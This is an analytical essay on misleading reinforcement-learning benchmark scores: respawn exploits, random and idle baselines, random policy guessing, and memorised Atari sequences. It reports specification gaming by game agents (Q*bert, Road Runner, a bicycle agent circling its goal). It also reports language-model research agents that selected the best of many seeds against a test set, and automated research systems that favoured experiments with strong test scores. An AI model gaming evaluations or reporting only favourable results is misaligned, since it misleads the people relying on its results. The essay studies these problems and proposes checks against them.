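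Wiehe and colleagues then tested their agents on average mass and highest mass instead of reward, which avoids the problem because neither measure can build up over several lives. The same problem could arise in GoBigger, a similar platform for teams of agents. Its default reward is the change in a player's total score, and it respawns a player immediately, at a random place, once other players have eaten all of its cells.

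### Scores compared with random play and with doing nothing

Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC on the full game and on a set of mini-games that each isolate one difficulty. In mini-games 3 and 6, the cell starts with a mass of 1,000, has no opponents and must eat pellets faster than it loses mass. The pellets lie along a square path in mini-game 3 and are scattered at random in mini-game 6. Both have an episodic version with a time limit and a continuing version without one. In the virus game, a cell with a mass of 3,000 must use viruses to break up a larger, motionless bot and then eat the pieces.

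The table compares the trained agents with a random policy and with an idle cell that eats and ejects nothing. The idle scores are calculated from the game's rules.

| Task | DQN | PPO | SAC | Random policy | Idle cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-game 3, episodic | 271 | 298 | −16 | −356 | about −64 |
| Mini-game 6, episodic | −426 | 812 | −681 | −657 | about −330 |
| Mini-game 3, continuing | −975 | −975 | −975 | −975 | −975 |
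| Mini-game 6, continuing | −828 | 5,064 | −968 | −973 | −975 |
| Virus game, episodic | −36 | −46 | −5 | −2,319 | 0 |
| Full game | 4 | 8 | 22 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the continuing version of mini-game 3, all three algorithms and the random policy scored −975. This is 25 minus the starting mass of 1,000, so every cell had shrunk to what seems to be the smallest possible size. Nothing in this game can eat the agent, so deaths did not cause the loss of mass. An idle cell that loses 0.2% of its mass per second shrinks from 1,000 to 25 in about 31 minutes of game time, or 110,000 frames.

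Equal scores don't show that the trained agents behaved randomly, because any policy that finds too little food ends up at the same minimum, whether it is slightly useful or useless. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent that strays from the path and loses sight of it has trouble finding it again. A human player scored −480, which means a final mass of 520.

The full game has a similar problem at the bottom of its scale. SAC's score of 22 is more than 300 times the random policy's 0.06, but the ratio is meaningless because the random score is so close to zero. The difference is about 22 pellets. A score of 22 corresponds to a mass of 47, and a cell needs at least 50 to split. The standard deviation across SAC's ten runs was 11.1, so SAC probably did better than chance, but not by enough to matter in this game. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that none of the three algorithms learned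 an effective policy.

The random policy is a poor baseline for the virus game because it does much worse than doing nothing. The game has no pellets and cells do not lose mass over time, so a cell that does nothing keeps its 3,000 units and scores 0, slightly better than any of the trained agents. All three algorithms beat the random policy by more than 2,200 points. The random policy probably lost its mass by ejecting it. Mohamed and colleagues report that all the trained agents ended up staying still, so they had learned to stop ejecting mass but had not learned anything about viruses.

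Some agents in the episodic mini-games also look weaker when compared with an idle cell instead of the random policy. In mini-game 6, DQN scored 231 points more than the random policy but about 100 fewer than a cell that did nothing would have. In mini-game 3, SAC's lead was 340 points over the random policy but only about 50 over the idle cell. PPO's scores of 812 and 5,064 in the two versions of mini-game 6 are far above both baselines, although its score in the continuing version fell to −618 when the arena had half as many pellets.

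A simple hand-written rule can be harder to beat than random or idle play. Wiehe and colleagues compared their agents with a bot that always headed for the cell or pellet with the most mass for its distance. In a pellet-collecting test, the random policy had an average mass of 18, their best learning algorithm 528 and the bot 527. The algorithm reached a higher peak than the bot (753 against 693), but its average is much weaker evidence of learning when compared with the bot's than with the random policy's.

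Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who built a simpler testbed described in *Forager*, write that "successful learning has not been demonstrated" in AgarCL. That is fair for the full game but too strong for some of the mini-games, given PPO's results on them.

### What happened when learning stopped

AgarCL is supposed to reward agents that keep learning. To test whether it does, Mohamed and colleagues froze policies partway through training and let them keep playing. They used an easier version of the game because no algorithm had learned to play the full one. They raised the number of pellets from 500 to 1,024 and replaced eaten pellets and viruses every 120 frames instead of every 600. PPO learned a reasonable policy in this version, and they froze copies of it after 32 million and 48 million steps and averaged the results over ten runs.

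The frozen policies did about as well as the learning agent at first, but then their performance collapsed. Mohamed and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed policy cannot keep up as the game changes. It is also weak evidence that the score did not come from respawns, because reward that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned should continue after learning stops.

The test does not show why the policies failed. Perhaps a policy that had recently played as a large cell no longer played well as a small one after it was eaten. If so, PPO's forgetting would be the cause, and a better fixed policy might have survived. Continued learning did not guarantee success either, because ordinary PPO began to decline before 100 million frames.

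The results with four bots instead of eight are less clear. In the main text, Mohamed and colleagues write that PPO learned a fairly stable way of collecting pellets and avoiding opponents, and that freezing the policy did not cause the same decline. In the appendix, they describe a test with four bots and 500 pellets in which the policies frozen at 32 million steps collapsed. They suspect that those frozen at 48 million steps would eventually have collapsed too.

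They also tried three additions to PPO meant to keep a neural network able to learn. The best of them, ReDo, resets inactive parts of the network and averaged 4,234 points, compared with 763 for ordinary PPO. According to the text, this experiment used the easier version of the game, although the table's heading refers to the full game. PPO scored 8 in the full game, which confirms that the figures are not comparable. The standard deviation of ReDo's scores across ten runs was 5,041, larger than their average.

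### Why a reset has to take back what progress earned

AgarCL's penalty for dying is a special case of a general rule about rewards for progress. Designers often add small rewards along the way to a distant goal, which is called reward shaping, but careless shaping can change which behaviour is best. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list that accompanies the article by Krakovna and colleagues, includes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received reward for progress towards a goal and no penalty for moving away from it. According to the list, it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

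Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that designers can avoid this. They assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and make the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential works like height on a hill. Without discounting, the agent gains points on the way up and loses the same number on the way down, so a round trip earns nothing. The bicycle's reward added points for the climb but didn't subtract them for the descent. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding rewards based on potential does not change which policies are optimal.

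Episodes complicate the rule. The discounted sum of the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The second term depends only on the starting state, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The first term depends on where the episode ends. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that this term can change which policy is best, and that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode prevents this.

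Suppose a maze game gives 5 points for finding the exit, and a designer adds a potential equal to the number of rooms the agent has visited. Policy A finds the exit after two rooms. Policy B visits ten rooms and then falls into a pit, which ends the episode. Without discounting, A's total is 5 + 2 = 7 and B's is 0 + 10 = 10, so B looks better. If the potential drops to zero at the end of the episode, both policies lose the points they gained for visiting rooms, so A scores 5 and B scores 0.

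In a continuing task, a respawn is a move like any other, so its reward should include the difference in potential between the state at death and the new starting state. If a designer treats each death as the end of an episode and leaves out this difference, the agent keeps $\Phi(\text{death}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ each time and can earn reward for the same progress again in the next life. This produced the extra 400 points in the five-life example.

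Mass serves as the potential in AgarCL, but it is also the goal. Setting it to zero at the end of the test would give every policy the same total, −25, so the score couldn't distinguish between them. The agent should keep its mass when the test stops and lose it at every respawn before then.

Even with a correct penalty for dying, an agent can still benefit from it. A slow cell regains its speed when it respawns. A cell already at a mass of 25 loses nothing by dying and may respawn nearer to food. Wiehe and colleagues' fixed penalty of 40 points would discourage this because it applies to cells of any size. AgarCL prevents a similar exploit with a rule from the original game. A player that eats too many viruses in quick succession loses mass faster for a while, even if it dies and respawns.

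### Games in which dying paid off

Other agents did learn to profit from dying. In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while avoiding enemies. In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents to play it with an evolutionary algorithm, the same general approach Sims used to breed creatures. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, one agent lured an opponent into following it over the edge of the pyramid. This earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat it forever.

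Each time the agent repeated the exploit, it ended with as many lives as before and a higher score. Penalizing lost lives would help only if the penalty were larger than the points gained from the exploit. Comparing the agent with random play would not have exposed the exploit, because the agent had learned it. Counting completed levels would have been more informative, because the agent's score rose without any progress through the game.

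Another agent in the same experiments found a bug. The game failed to move on to the second round, the platforms started to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why this happened.

In Road Runner, an agent trained by Saunders and colleagues in 2017 killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. Dying there can raise the total score if the agent can earn more points with its remaining lives on an easy level than on a hard one. The agent was probably good at the first level, but its total score would still be a misleading measure of how far it could get in the game.

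The third case is Tom Murphy's PlayFun (2013), a search program rather than a learning agent. It plays Nintendo games by trying sequences of button presses and choosing the ones with the best results. In Bubble Bobble, it let its character die on purpose to reach the respawn location. Penalizing lost points would not reveal this, because the benefit came from the new position, as it might for a small cell in AgarCL.

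Agents can exploit restarts even in games without deaths. *Specification Gaming Examples* also describes a football simulation in which the agent was supposed to score against a lone goalkeeper. Instead, it kicked the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw the ball back in, which gave the agent a clear shot.

### Whether an exploit counts as success

Researchers who use games to compare algorithms can defend these results. The designers of Q*bert chose the points for killing an enemy and the score needed for an extra life, and the program found a way to use both. Krakovna and colleagues accept this defence for tests of learning algorithms. They also point out that people admire some unexpected solutions, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and turned out to be pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. They place that move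 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum, and say that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

The Q*bert results show why it is hard to separate exploits from legitimate play. One agent lured an enemy over the edge, which the ordinary rules allow and a human player seeking a high score might also do. The other scored a million points through a fault in the program. A rule against exploiting bugs would therefore exclude only the second result, even though neither agent was progressing through the levels.

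Whether the exploit matters depends on what the researchers claim. If they claim that their algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour in Q*bert, both agents are evidence for it, as a memorised sequence of moves would be. If they claim that the agent can play Q*bert well, they need evidence that it can clear levels. If they claim that the algorithm is better than another one, a single run that exploits the bug can distort the comparison. For example, if nine runs score 10,000 points each and the tenth finds the bug and scores a million, the mean is 109,000 but the median is still 10,000.

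Krakovna and colleagues suggest that such distortions will become more common as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. The weaker algorithm may then score lower even though it ends up closer to what the designer wanted.

The defence applies only to reward that an agent had to learn to obtain. If deaths carried no penalty in AgarCL, the defence would apply to reward earned by an agent that learned to grow quickly and get eaten, but not to the 44,000 points that a random policy could collect under the same rule.

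## Control tasks solved by guessing a policy at random

Choosing each action at random keeps a pole upright for only 20 to 25 steps, but a policy picked at random can balance it perfectly. A neural network with random weights follows a fixed rule, and some of the possible rules happen to be good. Drawing enough networks and keeping the best one may therefore produce a skilled policy without learning from experience.

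In this case the score is good evidence of skill, because the chosen network can balance the pole, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network learned to do so.

### Ten thousand untrained networks

In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) used this method to measure the difficulty of five standard control tasks. They drew each weight of a small network independently from a standard normal distribution, ran the network for 20 episodes, and scored it by its average return. Then they redrew all the weights and repeated the test.

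The experiment covered 10,000 networks for each of three designs: one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers. This took 600,000 episodes per task. Repeating the experiment with bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) usually lowered the best scores.

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best average of any network | Solved by guessing |
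|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (limit of 200 steps) | 195 | 200.0 | Yes |
| Mountain Car with continuous control | 90 | 96.1 | Yes |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120.2 | No |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −60 | −72.8 | No |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold) | −140 | −635.3 | No |

Oller and colleagues took the thresholds from public leaderboards. They list ordinary Mountain Car among the tasks that simple networks can solve, but their best network needed about 120 steps to reach the top, ten more than the threshold.

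Cart Pole was by far the easiest. Over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer succeeded, averaging more than 195. These networks have eight weights and push right whenever one weighted sum of the four observations is larger than another. The action therefore depends only on the proportions of the four differences between the weights. Guessing a policy amounts to guessing a direction in four-dimensional space, which partly explains why it works so often.

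Success was much rarer in the continuous version of Mountain Car. Only the design with two hidden layers and no bias terms reached a score of 90, and at most about ten of its 10,000 networks did.

The full distribution of scores is more informative than the best score. On Cart Pole, most networks did badly, and average scores rose smoothly from the worst network to the best. Oller and colleagues take this as a sign that a learning algorithm could improve gradually. On Mountain Car, a large share of the networks never reached the top and got the minimum score of −200. An algorithm that starts with one of these networks has no information about which changes would help, so it has to explore.

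Networks with middling average scores usually succeeded from some starting positions and failed from others. On Cart Pole, some of the best individual episodes came from networks with fairly low averages, so one excellent episode is weak evidence of a good policy.

### Holding down one button

Some policies are even simpler than a random network. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a platform for testing agents on Atari games and compared five learning agents with three baselines: a random policy, a constant policy, and a mostly constant policy that repeated one action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. For the last two, the paper reports the best result from trying all 18 joystick actions.

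The learning agents used the same algorithm but received different descriptions of the game. Each trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more with learning switched off, and Bellemare and colleagues averaged the results over 30 such trials. A learning agent had the highest score in 40 of the 55 games, including Skiing, where it tied with the baselines. The constant policy won nine of the other games, the mostly constant policy four and the random policy two.

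| Game | Best learning agent | Random | Constant | Mostly constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 8,804 | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,937 |
| Road Runner | 68 | 36 | 900 | 858 |
| Freeway | 19.1 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| Private Eye | 684 | −754 | 0 | 1,947 |
| Asteroids | 907 | 1,527 | 140 | 540 |
| Double Dunk | −13.1 | −15.6 | 0 | −20.3 |

In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, which avoided losing points, like the idle cell in AgarCL's virus game. In Centipede, by contrast, the constant policy earned a lot of points. A planning program that could simulate the game in advance scored more than 110,000, so there was still a lot to learn. The learning agents were weak by later standards, but without the constant policy to compare against, their scores would have looked like respectable progress.

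In Freeway, as in AgarCL's full game, the random policy scored close to zero, so dividing by its score gave the learning agents normalized scores in the thousands. Bellemare and colleagues also tried a scale that sets the worst score among 37 baseline policies (one random, 18 constant and 18 mostly constant) to 0 and the best to 1. On that scale, the best learning agent scored about 0.85.

The constant policy has an advantage because its action is chosen as the best of 18 using the same scores that are then reported. Oller and colleagues made the same kind of selection on a larger scale, with 10,000 networks.

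### The best of many tries

If a randomly drawn policy passes a test with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent policies passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each random guess solves the task with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of $n = 300$ guesses succeeds is about 95%. For Cart Pole, where $p$ is about 0.03, 100 guesses give the same chance. On average, the first success takes $1/p$ guesses.

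The formula does not depend on why a policy passes. Suppose all 300 policies are equally mediocre, and each has a 1% chance of passing because it happens to get easy starting positions. Alternatively, suppose each policy has a 1% chance of being excellent, in which case it always passes, while the rest always fail. The chance of finding a winner is 95% in both cases, but the winners do very differently in a second test:

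| Why policies pass | Chance that one of 300 passes | Chance that the winner passes again |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky test episodes | 95% | 1% |
| A few excellent policies | 95% | 100% |

Retesting the best-scoring policy on fresh episodes corrects for luck in the original test, but it doesn't show how the experimenter found the policy. An excellent policy will score well again whether it came from training or from the 300th random draw. To tell the difference, readers need to know how many candidates the experimenter tried and how the others scored.

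The best of several trained agents can also misrepresent the algorithm that produced it. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the network's initial weights, produces a different agent. Patterson and colleagues therefore treat each run as one draw from an algorithm's distribution of results. When they trained the algorithm DQN on Mountain Car, the average agent needed about 425 steps to reach the goal, but most needed about 500 and some only 250. A researcher who kept the best run could report 250, and that agent might do just as well in a second test. The next agent trained with the same algorithm would still most likely need about 500.

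Keeping the best run is reasonable for someone who needs one working controller, but misleading when the result is meant to describe the algorithm. An algorithm that succeeds in one run out of 20 on average has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs.

### Research agents that choose their own seeds

Language-model agents can now run long series of experiments on their own, which makes a large $n$ easy to reach. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked a team of Claude agents to train a strong language model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

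Each round of this loop starts from the previous winner, so a lucky score can affect every later round. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between models. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was extremely low, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

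They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They tried this with two ideas the agents had developed on chat data. One worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other only on mathematics.

Agents can also select results without rerunning an experiment with different seeds. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines two automated research systems that could see test results when choosing which experiments to report. Both favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak.

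The resulting bias may be small. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared programs selected by research agents against fresh implementations of the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. The selected programs were more accurate by 0.38 or 0.45 percentage points, depending on how the agents worked, and the uncertainty intervals only just excluded zero. A gap of that size would matter mainly when two methods perform similarly.

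In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) describe a research agent that develops spacecraft controllers and includes a check for selection effects. They first train a baseline configuration with several seeds to measure chance variation. When the agent's search ends, they retrain its best configurations with new seeds and report the average, not the best run. They accept an improvement only if it is at least twice the standard deviation of the baseline results. These controllers learn by imitating an expert program, but the check would work equally well for reinforcement learning. Because it repeats the training, it tests the training recipe as well as the particular policy produced.

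### Whether guessing is a form of learning

One could object that random search learns from reward, since it uses the scores to choose which policy to keep. Sims's tall creatures also came from random variation and selection, and their falling was a learned exploit.

Sims's program, however, made altered copies of its winners, so later creatures built on earlier successes, whereas in random weight guessing the ten-thousandth network is no more likely to succeed than the first. Oller and colleagues make the same distinction. They suggest using "randomized search" for methods that are called "random search" but adjust where they search next.

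The objection is still partly right, because choosing a winner uses information from the rewards, though only a little. Picking one of $n$ candidates conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 5 bits for 33 networks and 13 bits for 10,000. If 5 bits of feedback are enough to solve Cart Pole, solving it is poor evidence that an algorithm can learn anything difficult, whether or not guessing counts as learning.

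Random guessing can also succeed on tasks that are not trivial. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of small random changes to the weights of already trained language models. They kept the 50 versions that did best on a set of sample problems and had them vote on the answer to each new problem. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, although those methods gave only one answer per question. Gan and Isola's explanation is that many of the weight settings close to those of a large trained model are specialists in particular tasks, so random changes often find one. On this view, most of the learning happened during the earlier training.

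Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from Gan and Isola's method but found that much of the improvement needed no search. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, one model's accuracy was 66.6% with a single answer and 91.7% with the method. The unchanged model reached 92.1% by voting over 50 varied answers, without using any reward. On a set of mathematics problems, voting alone raised accuracy from 63.3% to 77.7%, compared with 80.7% for the full method.

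Selection mattered more for weaker models, where it filtered out unreliable versions. Still, the Countdown result shows why a control without selection is useful. Comparing the selected versions only with the original model would have made gains that voting alone could produce look like results of the search.

### What a guessable task can still measure

A task that guessing can solve may still be useful for measuring how quickly and reliably an algorithm learns. On Cart Pole, Oller and colleagues' guessing procedure needs about 33 networks, or 670 episodes, on average to find a good policy. With 2,000 episodes, it succeeds about 95% of the time. An algorithm that needs 2,000 episodes and succeeds in 80% of its runs has solved the task, but less reliably than guessing.

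Guessing can also be competitive in newer tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that agents must work out without instructions. Its preview version ranked agents mainly by completed levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) used this version to compare random actions with an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1. With at most 4,000 actions per game, the random agent completed six levels across the three private games and the GPT-4.1 agent completed five. The GPT-4.1 result comes from a single run, so it doesn't show that the language model was worse than chance, but it gives no sign that the model helped. An untrained program, which kept track of the actions it had tried, completed ten levels.

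*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a full version that makes guessing much less rewarding. Its designers limit a random policy's chance of solving a level to 1 in 10,000, but tolerate lucky wins on introductory levels. In one of these, the chance is exactly 1 in 355. The score also drops as an agent uses more actions, so an agent that takes ten times as many as a human gets 1% of the credit for that level. Each attempt at a level ends after five times the number of actions a human typically takes, which leaves little room for repeated guessing.

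*CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments for AI agents, uses a looser limit. It ran a random key-pressing program ten times on each task, and tightened, dropped or replaced four measures that the program passed too easily. The program then passed each remaining measure in fewer than half of its sessions. That may be strict enough for an agent that gets one session, but if random key-pressing passes a measure 40% of the time, at least one of five sessions will pass it 92% of the time. A safe limit for $p$ therefore depends on how many attempts an agent can make.

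## Atari programs that replay a memorised sequence

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, but programmers could make a game look unpredictable by running a number generator on every frame, starting at the title screen. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that a human player waits a slightly different time before starting each game, so the generator has reached a different number when play begins. A computer program has no such delay, so it gets the same game if it presses the same buttons on the same frames.

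The Arcade Learning Environment, the platform on which Bellemare and colleagues tested their constant and random policies, originally started every episode from exactly the same state. In almost all its games, the next state depends only on the current state and the action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

In a deterministic Atari game, the starting state and the sequence of actions determine the whole score. An agent that has found a high-scoring sequence can therefore replay it for the same score every time without looking at the screen. This policy is open-loop, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what it observes.

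### How the Brute finds its sequence

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called the Brute, which some of them wrote to exploit this. It works as follows:

1. The Brute stores every game it plays as a path through a tree. The root is the start of the game and each branch is an action. Each point in the tree stands for one complete history, meaning all the actions so far and the screens and rewards that followed them.
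2. When a game ends, the Brute works backwards along the path it has just taken. It gives each action a value equal to the reward that came immediately plus the value of the best known action at the next point.
3. In the next game, it chooses the action with the highest value at each point, so it follows the best path it has found so far.
4. Occasionally it picks an action at random instead. If it has never tried that action at that point, the game leaves the known tree. All the actions there are equally unknown, so the Brute plays at random until the game ends, then adds the new path to the tree.

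In a deterministic game without discounting, the value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\hat{q}(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat{q}(h',b)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $h'$ is the history that results. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity. The formula gives a lower bound, because the Brute can certainly earn that much again and an untried branch might earn more.

Suppose the Brute presses left, left and fire in its first game and earns 10 points. Pressing left at the start now has a value of 10. In the second game, it presses left again, but then happens to press right and fire, and earns 30 points. The value of the opening move rises to 30, and the third game will repeat left, right, fire. One trial of each action is enough because the outcome never varies.

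The Brute explores less at points it has visited often, so the start of its sequence changes less and less while it keeps searching for better endings. Machado and colleagues give two versions of the exploration rule, which differ by a factor of about ten. At a point visited 1,000 times, the chance of a random action is about 0.7% under one version and 0.07% under the version listed with the experimental settings.

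### Scores in identical games

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods on five games. One was DQN, which learns from the screen with a neural network. The other, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, uses a simpler learning rule and a hand-designed description of the shapes on the screen. Each method played for 50 million frames, and its score was the average over the last 100 episodes, with learning and exploration still switched on.

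| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |

The Brute won clearly on Asterix and Space Invaders and lost on the other three games. One of the losses was Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. Holding down a single button scored 21 on Freeway in earlier tests by Bellemare and colleagues, but the Brute evidently never found that sequence, even though its tree contains it. Random play almost never gets the chicken across, so the Brute had few rewards to build on.

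The Brute did much better in an earlier comparison from 2015, in which Bellemare and colleagues reported that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues point out that this result came from a different evaluation protocol, so it doesn't contradict theirs. The learning methods it was compared with had also changed, since Blob-PROST dates from 2016.

The protocol strongly affects the score of a program like the Brute. An episode can last 18,000 frames, and the agents chose a new action every five frames, so they made up to 3,600 choices per episode. Even with a 0.07% chance of a random action at each choice, only about 7% of full-length games would follow the whole best sequence. Averages taken during learning therefore probably understate the score the sequence could earn. If the experimenters had switched exploration off, the Brute would have earned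 its best score every time.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change to the platform to expose memorised sequences. At each time step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They called these sticky actions and set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. They then repeated the whole experiment, so the Brute could train under the new conditions as well. Its average on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. The table shows the change in each score:

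| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | −96% | −18% | −11% |
| Beam Rider | −62% | −12% | −3% |
| Freeway | −100% | −1% | −2% |
| Seaquest | −87% | −10% | +2% |
| Space Invaders | −90% | −19% | +2% |

The collapse occurs when a repeated action changes what happens on the screen and the game reaches a history that is not in the Brute's tree. The Brute has no data on that history, even if the screen looks almost the same as one it has seen many times, so it goes back to choosing actions at random.

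A simple example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a memorised sequence has 100 steps, each action differs from the one before it, and a single repeat ruins the result. The sequence survives with probability $(1-\varsigma)^{100}$:

| Chance of a repeat at each step | Chance that all 100 steps go as planned |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 25% | about 1 in 3 trillion |

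An agent that watches the screen can press the button again. If each repeat takes only one extra step, the agent will make the same 100 moves in about 133 steps on average.

Real games require less precision than this example. If only 10 of the 100 actions have to be exact, the sequence still works 5.6% of the time even at $\varsigma = 0.25$. The chance that the environment repeats the old action exactly $k$ times before the new one takes effect is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$ (the paper prints this with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped), so the average delay is only a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second. This helps explain why the learning methods lost so little.

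Sticky actions do not affect a policy that always selects the same action, because repeating that action changes nothing. Hausknecht and Stone noticed this limitation in 2015 when they tried a similar method. The constant policy that beat every learning agent on Centipede would do just as well with sticky actions, so researchers still need to compare their agents with it.

### Other ways to disturb a sequence

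Hausknecht and Stone evolved two agents on Atari games and tested them. One had evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences. The other had evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step, which made it weaker in the deterministic games but more tolerant of noise. A good disturbance should lower the memorising agent's score without lowering the other agent's.

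Random actions stopped the memorising agent from doing well even at a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the previous action worked just as well and reduced the noise-tolerant agent's performance less. Hausknecht and Stone also tried waiting a random 0 to 499 frames before letting the agent play. This changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. However, it also greatly reduced the noise-tolerant agent's performance.

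Machado and colleagues, however, write that programs like the Brute still perform well with random waiting times. The two findings are compatible. The memorising agent had evolved from a single starting state and could not adapt to a new one during the test. A program that trains with random waiting times can memorise a separate sequence for each of them, since the game is still deterministic once play begins. Starting from positions taken from human games has the same weakness.

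Completely random actions cause a different problem, because an agent cannot guard against them. In Q*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can release the joystick early and will probably stop in time.

Sticky actions soon became common in Atari research. *Dopamine* (2018) introduced a software framework for training agents, with sticky actions on by default. They usually lowered scores in its experiments, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still outperformed DQN. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent also beat the human baseline with sticky actions. Modern Atari scores therefore don't generally depend on replaying a list of button presses.

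### Memorising a false reward

A neural network can also memorise in less obvious ways than the Brute. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this by altering the reward. In Cart Pole, for example, they divided the pole's angles into three ranges and, with a certain probability for each range, multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1. They trained agents on the altered rewards and tested them on the original ones.

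Each starting state had its own set of multipliers, which stayed the same every time the agent began there. An agent that always trains from one starting state can therefore learn the false reward, while an agent that trains from 100 receives 100 conflicting sets of multipliers, with only the true reward in common. Experiments that give language models a new random reward for each answer are different because they leave no pattern to memorise.

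With a single starting state, the agents learned the false reward. With 100 starting states, they could not memorise all the multipliers and learned the true reward. Performance collapsed when the experimenters randomised every range. A simulated robot arm that throws a ball into a box gave similar results, though they varied more between runs.

Cart Pole is a weak version of this test, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Any positive reward encourages the agent to keep the pole up longer, so an agent that has memorised a false reward can still do well on the true one. Even when all three multipliers are random, at least one of them is positive seven times out of eight.

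They also used a task in which the agent uncovers a picture of a handwritten digit bit by bit and has to name the digit. They gave random labels to 10,000 training images. A large enough network memorised all the labels but, because they were random, could not name the digits in new images.

These experiments show that an algorithm can memorise, but not whether a particular agent has. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared scores from the training starts with scores from 100 new ones. On the throwing task, agents trained from one start averaged −101 on the new starts, those trained from five averaged −53, and those trained from 100 averaged −50. Five starts were enough for this task, but when the arm had to choose between five boxes, a gap between old and new starts remained even after training on 100.

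### Walking without looking

It would be wrong to conclude that a policy that ignores its observations must be worthless. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, run and swim by moving each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm. The target position of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

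Here $a_i$ sets the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at a different speed in each half of the cycle. The formula doesn't depend on what the robot is doing, so a programmer could calculate all the target positions in advance.

A search program set the numbers, about a dozen per robot, by trying different values and keeping those that led to high returns. The table compares the results with those of SAC and DDPG, with a budget of one million steps for each of the three methods. The last column shows the rhythm's results with three million steps.

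| Task | SAC | DDPG | Fixed rhythm | Fixed rhythm, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 240 | 25 | 356 | 357 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 11,267 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Ant | 4,514 | 265 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 563 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,240 | 1,241 | 2,056 |

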